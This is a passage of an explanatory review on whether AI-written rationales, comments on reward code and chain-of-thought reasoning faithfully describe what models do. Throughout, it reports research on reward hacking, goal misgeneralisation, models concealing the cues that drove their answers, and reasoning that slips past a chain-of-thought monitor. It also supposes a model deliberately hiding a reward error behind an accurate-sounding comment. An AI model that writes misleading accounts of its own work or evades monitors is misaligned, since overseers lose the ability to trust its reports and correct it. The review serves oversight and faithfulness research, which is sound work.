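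The diagnostic rules also raise false alarms. The running and hopping tasks have no definition of success, so the software recorded 0% success alongside returns of around 2,000 and reported reward hacking every time. The model responded by removing useful reward terms.

Wang and colleagues suspect false alarms on KeyCorridor as well. They switched off their rules for diagnosing training one at a time, leaving the reward terms alone, and ran three seeds for each version. Success rose from 71% to 100% without the reward-hacking rule and fell to 18% without the plateau rule. But the plateau rule needs more than 1,000 episodes, so removing it can't affect a 500-episode probe. That 53-point drop was therefore chance, and the rise to 100% could easily be chance too.

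### What 49 failed rewards had in common

Wang and colleagues also labelled 49 reward functions by their main fault. They judged that 23 flooded the agent with reward and 17 reflected a misunderstanding of the environment's meaning or interface. The other 9 were rare or mixed cases, including one reward that was too weak. Flooding was the more common fault in the continuous MuJoCo tasks, and misunderstanding was the more common one in MiniGrid.

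The 17 misunderstandings are the most likely to involve a false rationale. In MiniGrid, action 0 turns the agent left and action 2 moves it forward, but the model sometimes treated the numbers as compass directions. If a line commented "reward moving up" checks for action 0, it rewards turning left. Other functions looked up information that the environment doesn't provide, which can leave a reward term that never applies. Wang and colleagues didn't compare comments with code, so the number of false comments among the 17 is unknown.

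The researchers then had another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, label the 49 functions independently. It identified all 17 misunderstandings but only 15 of the 23 flooded rewards. Of the 34 times it assigned one of these two labels, 32 matched the human label. This is encouraging for review by a model, although the researchers made the human labels themselves and nobody outside the team checked them.

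The counts can't serve as error rates, because all 49 functions came from rewards that the system had already sent back for revision. This sample over-represents faults that damage training and leaves out false comments on rewards that worked the first time. Gao and colleagues' printed rewards have the opposite bias because they mostly come from successful searches. Neither sample shows how often a model's first draft contains a false description of its own code.

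### Judging behaviour against the text

A task score often can't distinguish good behaviour from bad behaviour that reaches the same goal. *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a humanoid told to walk to a package, stand behind it, maintain contact and push it to a target. Policies trained on Eureka's rewards sometimes threw the package there instead.

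RDA splits the instruction into subtasks and writes a reward term for each. After training, GPT-5 reviews videos of the policy, scores each subtask from 0 to 1 and explains the score. It then revises the subtasks and the code. Since every term has a sentence stating its purpose, this comes close to checking a rationale against behaviour.

On the package task, the policy soon reached full success, but its alignment with the instruction was only 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1. The humanoid was leaning its torso on the box. GPT-5's diagnosis was that the reward for moving the box forward had outweighed the one for hand contact. The revised code multiplies the forward reward by the smaller of the two hands' contact values, so pushing with the torso or one hand no longer earns it. Alignment eventually rose to 0.68, compared with 0.28 for Eureka.

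Video also added far more than term statistics did. Lee and colleagues started from Eureka, which gives the model only numbers, and let it continue from the best earlier policy. This version reached an average alignment of 0.35 over two tasks, and adding video analysis raised the average to 0.82. The alignment scores came from GPT-4.1, which may miss some of the same things GPT-5 misses, so a test with human judges would be more convincing.

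Qian and colleagues used human judges only to evaluate the finished agents. Their system, L2HR, writes separate rewards for choosing subtasks and for carrying them out. Thirty people watched videos and rated from 1 to 5 how well each agent followed the written instruction. On instructions about the order of deliveries, agents trained with L2HR averaged 4.76 and agents trained with ordinary rewards averaged 2.42. On instructions about the order of chopping vegetables in a kitchen task, the averages were 4.47 and 1.70.

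In another of their tasks, the agent was supposed to avoid a stool on its way to pick up or drop an egg, but the ordinary rewards applied the stool penalty only at the moment of picking up or dropping. On a hand-written measure of avoidance, where 0 is best, policies trained on these rewards averaged −35.2, worse than the −23.4 of policies trained with no stool penalty. L2HR's policies averaged −3.8. The poor result showed that something was wrong, but finding the problem with the penalty's timing required reading the code.

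### Whether the reward or the training is at fault

Bad behaviour doesn't always come from the reward. On DoorKey-8×8, agents trained on the task's own reward succeeded 2.3% of the time. "Rewards reaching the goal" would be a true description of that code, but the agents reached the goal too rarely to learn from the reward. Training can also stop too early. On the hopping task, extending training from 1,000 to 1,600 episodes with the same reward raised the return from 453 to 882.

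Wang and colleagues measured how much the choice of reward matters by training on every combination of five generated rewards and five random seeds. Differences between the rewards accounted for 96% of the variance in success on DoorKey-8×8 (95% interval 66% to 100%), 50% on KeyCorridor (0% to 90%), and 7% on the hopping task (0% to 63%). A failure on DoorKey-8×8 is therefore a good reason to inspect the code, while a poor hopping run gives little evidence about the code.

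Training results also depend on the learning algorithm. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, warn that designers who adjust a reward until training works can overfit it to the algorithm they use, so the same reward may fail with another. Whether a comment accurately describes the code doesn't depend on the algorithm, so a result that changes with the algorithm can't show whether the comment is accurate. A policy may even learn a goal other than the one its reward defines.

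A tester can often tell whether the reward or the training is at fault by comparing two returns. The tester records the bad behaviour, constructs or demonstrates the behaviour the rationale describes, and computes the return of each with the reward code. If the bad behaviour earns more, the reward is at fault, as with the agent that earned 1.6 by circling but could have earned only 1.20 by reaching the goal. If the described behaviour earns more, as on DoorKey-8×8 with the task's own reward, the training is at fault because the agent failed to find or learn that behaviour.

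The same calculation helps with the signs that different mismatches leave in training, since most of them have an innocent explanation too.

| Mismatch | Possible sign in training | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong sign | The agent does the opposite of what the text describes | It never discovered the described behaviour |
| Missing target | Speed passes the stated value | Training ended before the agent learned to control its speed |
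| Weak priority | The term for the main aim falls as the total rises | The agent is still learning to balance the aims |
| Missing stage order | The agent earns a later stage's reward without the earlier stage | The simulator registered the earlier stage wrongly |
| Dead term | The term's contribution stays flat | The agent hasn't reached the states where it applies |

Training is most likely to reveal a mismatch when the error changes which behaviour earns the most reward and the agent explores enough to find that behaviour. It often won't reveal a false comment on a term with little weight, such as a smoothness penalty worth 0.003, or a wrong sign on a term that a stronger one outweighs. It also won't reveal errors in states that the trained agent never enters. For example, if an ant always runs forward, training won't show that its heading reward can favour running backwards unless something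 turns the ant round.

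## What a rationale is evidence of

Take a rationale for the ant's reward that reads, "Encourages running to the target." A reader might draw three conclusions from it:

- The code gives more reward for getting closer to the target.
- An ant trained on this code will head for the target wherever it is.
- The language model that wrote the code was trying to get the ant to the target.

Running the code is enough to check the conclusion about the reward. The conclusion about the ant also depends on what the ant learned in training, and the conclusion about the language model depends on how the model produced the code. A rationale that describes every line of code correctly can therefore still leave a reader with wrong conclusions about the ant and the language model.

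### What the trained agent pursues

An agent can learn a goal other than the one its reward defines. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) studied agents that remain competent in unfamiliar situations but pursue the wrong goal there, and so earn little reward. They call this *goal misgeneralisation*.

Their best-known experiment uses CoinRun, a simple platform game. The agent starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. The only reward is 10 for reaching the coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end, and the agent learned to reach it reliably. When Langosco and colleagues then put the coin in random places, the agent still got to the right-hand end competently but generally ignored the coin.

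The rationale "Gives 10 for collecting the coin and nothing otherwise" would be complete and accurate for this reward. It would pass every test of the code, and the agent's scores in training would seem to confirm it. But when the coin is always on the right, an agent that seeks coins earns the same reward as one that just moves right, so neither the code nor the scores show which kind of agent training has produced.

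A later paper, *CoinRun* (2023), repeated the experiment with 100,000 training levels. When the coin moved, the trained agent got it only 3.63 percentage points more often than a baseline agent, which got it 55.5% of the time. An agent can run into the coin by accident, so a success rate above half is poor evidence that the agent is pursuing it.

More varied training helps agents learn the intended goal. Langosco and colleagues greatly improved the result by placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of each level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. The reward was the same in all these versions, so the same rationale described it accurately even though the agents learned different goals.

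Sometimes the rationale is ambiguous in the same way as the training. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. A rationale such as "Rewards reaching the yellow line" would not specify whether the colour or the shape matters, and neither did the training.

For the ant, a tester would move the target to one side. If the target was always straight ahead during training, running to the target and running straight ahead earned the same reward, and moving the target would separate the two. Even then, the result only narrows the possibilities. The CoinRun agent might have been heading for the wall at the end of the level or moving right, and Langosco and colleagues needed further experiments to favour the second explanation.

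### What the writer was aiming at

A *faithful explanation* reports what produced an output. A rationale may describe the code accurately and still be unfaithful. For example, a model might copy a term from an earlier reward because that reward scored well, then describe the term correctly but give a different reason for including it.

In RF-Agent, the design idea comes before the code and the description comes after it, so only the idea can influence the code. Scores drop without the idea, which suggests that it has some influence, but not that it gives the main reason for the code. A more direct test would be to edit the idea, for instance by replacing "smooth" with "fast", and see whether the model writes different code.

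*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes how Lanham and colleagues ran this kind of test on models' reasoning. They cut the reasoning short or inserted mistakes into it, then checked whether the answer changed. The effect varied a lot between tasks.

In a more common method, the researcher asks a multiple-choice question with and without a hint, such as a user's opinion about the answer, and keeps the cases where the hint changed the model's answer. The reasoning counts as faithful if it acknowledges the hint. In an earlier study that Young cites, Chen and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

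Young tested 12 open-weight models on 498 questions with six kinds of hint. The rate at which models acknowledged the hints ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. For hints that exploited the models' tendency to be consistent, it was only 35.5%. A keyword search found an acknowledgment in about 87.5% of the models' working notes but in only 28.6% of their final answers. A design idea or a comment is usually part of the final answer, so readers of a rationale may be seeing the less informative of the two texts.

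These percentages also depend on the method used to decide what counts as an acknowledgment. In a companion paper, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), Young applied three automatic methods to the same 10,276 cases. The methods gave overall rates of 69.7%, 74.4% and 82.6%, and the choice of method could reverse the ranking of models.

These figures show that current models often leave out something that changed their answer, so a plausible account of why a model wrote a term needs separate evidence. They don't estimate how often a design idea is unfaithful, because a planted hint is one known influence on a choice between four answers, while a reward function reflects many influences that nobody planted.

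### Correct information inside, wrong words outside

Examining a model's internal activity does not necessarily show whether its explanation is sound. A *probe* is a small classifier whose input is a language model's *hidden states*, the numbers the model computes as it processes each word. A probe may recover a true fact about the code from the hidden states behind an explanation even if the explanation is wrong.

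Ananthula and Kumarappan (2026), in *Decodable but Not Faithful*, tested that conclusion. Their models read a short program, wrote an explanation in prose, and then filled in structured claims about the program, such as its running time. During training, an extra classifier had to predict the correct claims from the average hidden state over the explanation. The training loss was

L = L_LM + λ₁·L_claim + λ₂·L_cons

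where L_LM measures how well the model predicts the next word, L_claim covers the structured claims, and L_cons covers the extra classifier.

The classifier recovered the correct claims with 98.6% accuracy, compared with 28.6% in a model trained without L_cons, but the prose was still wrong. Given a program for selection sort, which repeatedly finds the smallest remaining item in a list, one model filled in the correct running time, proportional to n². Its explanation was "Computes the sum of a list with a single pass", with a running time proportional to n. In a follow-up run, the classifier was again almost perfect, but the prose stated the right running time in only about 18% of cases, below the 33% expected from guessing among three options.

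Ananthula and Kumarappan acknowledge that they trained the models on programs paired with mismatched explanations, so the models learned to write prose that didn't fit the code. The models were also tiny by current standards, with two to four layers or, in the follow-up, the 124 million parameters of GPT-2. The 18% is therefore not evidence of how often a current model misdescribes code. Increasing λ₂ from 1 to 10,000 didn't improve the prose, but there was little reason to expect it to when the training explanations were mismatched.

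The narrower finding still holds. A model's hidden states can contain the right information even when the model writes something false, so a successful probe doesn't show that the text is true.

Another of their experiments used Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. They paired correct proofs with text describing a failure, and broken proofs with text describing success. They then trained a classifier on the hidden states behind the text. Its output matched the text 100% of the time and Lean's result 1% of the time. A probe that reads the hidden states behind "smoothness penalty" could likewise indicate smoothness even if the formula beside it computes something else.

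### Rewarding an explanation for how it looks

Many language models go through *preference optimisation*, a stage of training that favours responses that people, or a *reward model* standing in for them, rate highly. A reward model is a neural network that scores text, unlike the reward programs discussed so far. The ratings depend only on the response, so they don't measure whether an explanation reports how the language model reached its answer.

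In the Math Book experiment from *Truthful or Fabricated?* (Ferreira, Aziz and Titov, 2025), a small Llama model with 8 billion parameters answered algebra questions. The prompt included solved problems, among them the question itself, and an instruction not to use the solutions. To test whether the model used them anyway, the researchers replaced the relevant solution with an unrelated one. Accuracy fell by 18.1 percentage points, but the share of explanations acknowledging use of the solutions changed by only 1.6 points.

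They then had the model write 16 responses to each question and let a reward model choose the best. Accuracy rose from 75.2% to 93.6%, and the share of responses that admitted using the solutions fell from 2.7% to 1.7%. Choosing the best of 16 also helps a model without the solutions, so the gain in accuracy isn't by itself a sign of more cheating. The accuracy gap between models with and without the solutions narrowed slightly, from 18.8 to 15.0 points.

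The evidence is clearer in their other experiment, BiasQA. The model was told to avoid stereotypes, then chose "his" or "her" for a sentence about someone's profession. Choosing the best of 16 responses raised the share of stereotyped answers from 56.7% to 72.4%. The gap between this share and the share when a neutral word replaced the profession grew from 7.6 to 20.9 points, while acknowledgments rose only from 23.3% to 30.3%.

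Their remedy gives the reward model some evidence about what caused the answer, which they call *causal attribution*. It works as follows:

1. The model answers the original question.
2. It answers again after software removes the forbidden cue, such as the solution or the profession.
3. If the answer changes, software adds a sentence to the original response admitting that the model used the cue.
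4. The reward model scores the response with this sentence included, and can lower the score.

A stricter version adds the sentence only if the answer was correct (or stereotyped) with the cue but not without it. The table shows the share of unfaithful explanations after training on preferences from the larger of two reward models. An explanation counts as unfaithful if the model gave such an answer only with the cue and didn't acknowledge the cue.

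| Training | Math Book | BiasQA |
|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 27.2% | 14.1% |
| Ordinary reward model | 33.9% | 25.0% |
| Admission added if the answer changed | 35.2% | 7.5% |
| Stricter version | 32.5% | 11.7% |

The remedy works well on BiasQA but hardly at all on Math Book, where the differences between the last three rows are close to the variation between runs. Ordinary preference training doesn't always do harm. With the smaller reward model, unfaithful explanations on BiasQA fell from 14.1% to 9.8% under ordinary training. Both experiments required knowing in advance which cue to remove.

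The remedy would be easier to apply when RF-Agent's model rates a reward alongside its design idea. Software could run the code and attach the result to the idea. For example, the result might be that the "smoothness" penalty changes with the distance between two hands even when neither hand is moving.

### Reasoning under a wrong reward

A model can also keep restating its assigned task in its reasoning after training has taught it to do something else. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Yan and Hewitt, 2026) uses three tasks where this can be measured exactly. Each task has a stated intent, given as a fixed sentence in the prompt, and two reward functions written as code, one that implements the intent and one that rewards something different.

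| Task | Stated intent | Wrong reward |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Write at most N words | 1 for more than N words, otherwise 0 |
| Judging | Judge two responses fairly | Highest for giving a response by Gemini a score of 0.9 out of 1 |
| Coding | Pass all the test cases | 1 for passing some of ten tests but not all, otherwise 0 |

Three open-weight models were trained on each reward, and another model, GPT-5.6 Luna, monitored them. It read the prompt, the stated intent and the trained model's reasoning, and judged whether the trained model was pursuing the intent.

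Models trained on the wrong reward violated the intent in 87% of their outputs on average, compared with 5% for models trained on the right one. The monitor flagged only 18% of the violations. On the length task, some outputs were three times the limit, even though the reasoning was mostly about staying within it. On the coding task, the reasoning sometimes shrank to a phrase such as "Output code".

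However, reasoning can help cause a behaviour that it doesn't describe. Yan and Hewitt gave the length-task reasoning to the original, untrained models and had them write the output. These models exceeded the limit 85 to 93% of the time, even though about nine in ten of their own responses would fit within it. The reasoning tended to list many topics to cover, which leads to a long answer even when length is never mentioned as a goal.

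The monitor never saw the output. On the length task, a program that counts words would have caught every violation.

A language model that writes reward code could develop the same habit if its own training rewarded the wrong thing. Its rationales would restate the user's request while the code did something else. Yan and Hewitt didn't test this, but their results suggest that a rationale which closely follows the prompt is weak evidence that the code follows it.

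### Describing a reward from its scores

Yan and Hewitt's remedy is to describe in words what the reward favours. They store outputs and rewards at intervals during training and pick the five prompts where the rewards varied most. They give GPT-5.6 Terra the outputs for those prompts with their rewards, along with the stated intent and a warning that the reward may not follow it. GPT-5.6 Terra then writes eight candidate descriptions, and they keep the one that most increases an untrained model's reward when added to its prompt. Finally, they run a new round of training with this description in half of the prompts, which teaches the model to mention the rewarded behaviour in its reasoning.

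After this training, the share that the monitor flagged rose from 18% to 85% on average. False alarms also rose, most of all on the judging task. That task's correct reward favours equal scores because people had liked the two responses equally. The phrase "as close as possible to an exact tie", regardless of quality, accurately describes that reward, but when the reasoning repeated this description, the monitor flagged it as misconduct.

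Since the rewards are code, readers can check the published descriptions against them. Yan and Hewitt print 18 descriptions, some of which match the code and some of which don't. Most of the descriptions of length rewards are right. One for Nemotron, an NVIDIA model, states the exact limit of 1,351 words.

The descriptions for judging are nearly right. If p is the score given to Gemini's response, the wrong reward is 1 − |p − 0.9|, which rises until p reaches 0.9 and then falls. One description recommends "about 0.9 or more", but a score of 1.0 earns only 0.9, the same as a score of 0.8.

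The coding descriptions are worse. All three descriptions of the wrong reward mention incorrect or failing solutions, but none says that a solution must also pass at least one test. A program that fails all ten tests fits these descriptions but earns nothing. Yan and Hewitt report that models trained with the descriptions sometimes failed every test, and the missing condition may be part of the reason. For the correct reward, two of the three descriptions say that the scorer prefers familiar or reference-style code and may reject valid alternatives, but the reward code only runs ten tests.

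These errors could survive because the procedure keeps the description that raises the reward most, and advice to write faulty code can do that even if it leaves out half of the condition.

### How far to rely on a rationale

The best argument for rationales is that code alone can't reveal a misunderstanding. A penalty of 0.01 times the distance between two hands can't be judged right or wrong without a stated purpose. Once the comment gives that purpose as smooth movement, the error is easy to demonstrate. Rationales also give testers a place to start, and many of the claims in them are accurate, such as the comment in *REvolve* about giving precedence to penalties.

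Young cites Baker and colleagues' argument that a model's reasoning may help people spot bad behaviour even if it doesn't reflect everything that happens inside the model. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026), which examines models that depart from a task requiring them to be faithful, offers some support. When a model reasoned explicitly towards faithfulness, it almost always acted faithfully.

However, a fluent rationale can persuade a reader without being true, and neither a model reviewer nor a training score is certain to reveal the problem. Ferreira and colleagues found in their experiments that training on ratings can widen the gap between how convincing an explanation is and how faithful it is.

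It is harder to tell an honest error from a deliberate one, because the two look the same in writing. The extra minus sign in RF-Agent's reversed smoothness term, −exp(−0.2·s), was probably a slip, but a model deliberately rewarding fast motion and hiding it could have written the same line with the same comment. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* reports similar failures with different reasoning behind them. GPT-4o's reasoning was most often about the document's structure and never mentioned that the model was overriding the task, while a Claude model's reasoning often replaced the task with a safety assessment.

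Repeated sampling can narrow down the cause of a false comment. If the extra minus sign appears in 1 of 50 rewards written from the same prompt, it is probably a slip. If it appears in 45, the cause is systematic and could be a fixed misunderstanding, an aim, or a line in the prompt that the model copies. A tester can check for a copied line by removing the suspected line and sampling again, much as Ferreira and colleagues removed the solution from the prompt. To distinguish a misunderstanding from an aim, the tester could ask the model in a separate conversation what −exp(−0.2·s) favours. A correct answer makes a misunderstanding less likely but doesn't establish intent.

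Whether an error was a slip or deliberate matters for deciding how far to trust the model's other work. Slips should be scattered and mostly harmless, while deliberate errors would be concentrated where they serve some purpose. The distinction doesn't matter for correcting the reward, since the same edit fixes both kinds of error. Either way, a rationale is useful for finding claims to test, but it doesn't justify skipping the tests.

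### Objectives that nobody can read

Many systems have no reward code to compare with an explanation. The reward models Ferreira and colleagues used have billions of parameters and no named terms. The goal the CoinRun agent learned isn't written down anywhere.

Reward code is useful for research on such systems because researchers can check a description against the code itself. They can count how often a model's descriptions are false, which errors reviewers miss, and whether hiding the names helps. A method that can't detect a false description of a ten-line program deserves little trust on a neural network. Yan and Hewitt's procedure for inferring descriptions needs only outputs and scores, so it could also be run on a reward that nobody can read. It might well produce another confident sentence about reference-style code, and nobody could check that sentence against a definition. A tester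 could still submit a correct but unusual solution and see what score it gets.

Success on reward code is harder to generalise. A model that comments on a program can read the program, so a false comment is an error of reading or writing. A model that explains its own answer may have no access to the process that produced it. The share of false comments in reward code therefore doesn't estimate the share of false self-explanations, which could be higher or lower.

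A trained system may not have a single objective to describe. Langosco and colleagues found that the part of their CoinRun agent that chooses actions and the part that predicts future reward had learned different substitutes for the goal of reaching the coin. A statement about "the agent's goal" could therefore be true of only one part.

Tests that change an input and watch the result also work on other systems. Moving the coin, removing the solution from the prompt and moving two motionless hands apart are all tests of this kind, and none requires access to the system's internals. Proofs that cover every input are mostly unavailable for these systems, because they need a formula short enough to analyse. If a system has no such formula, an explanation of it can pass every test people think of and still be wrong in a situation nobody tried.
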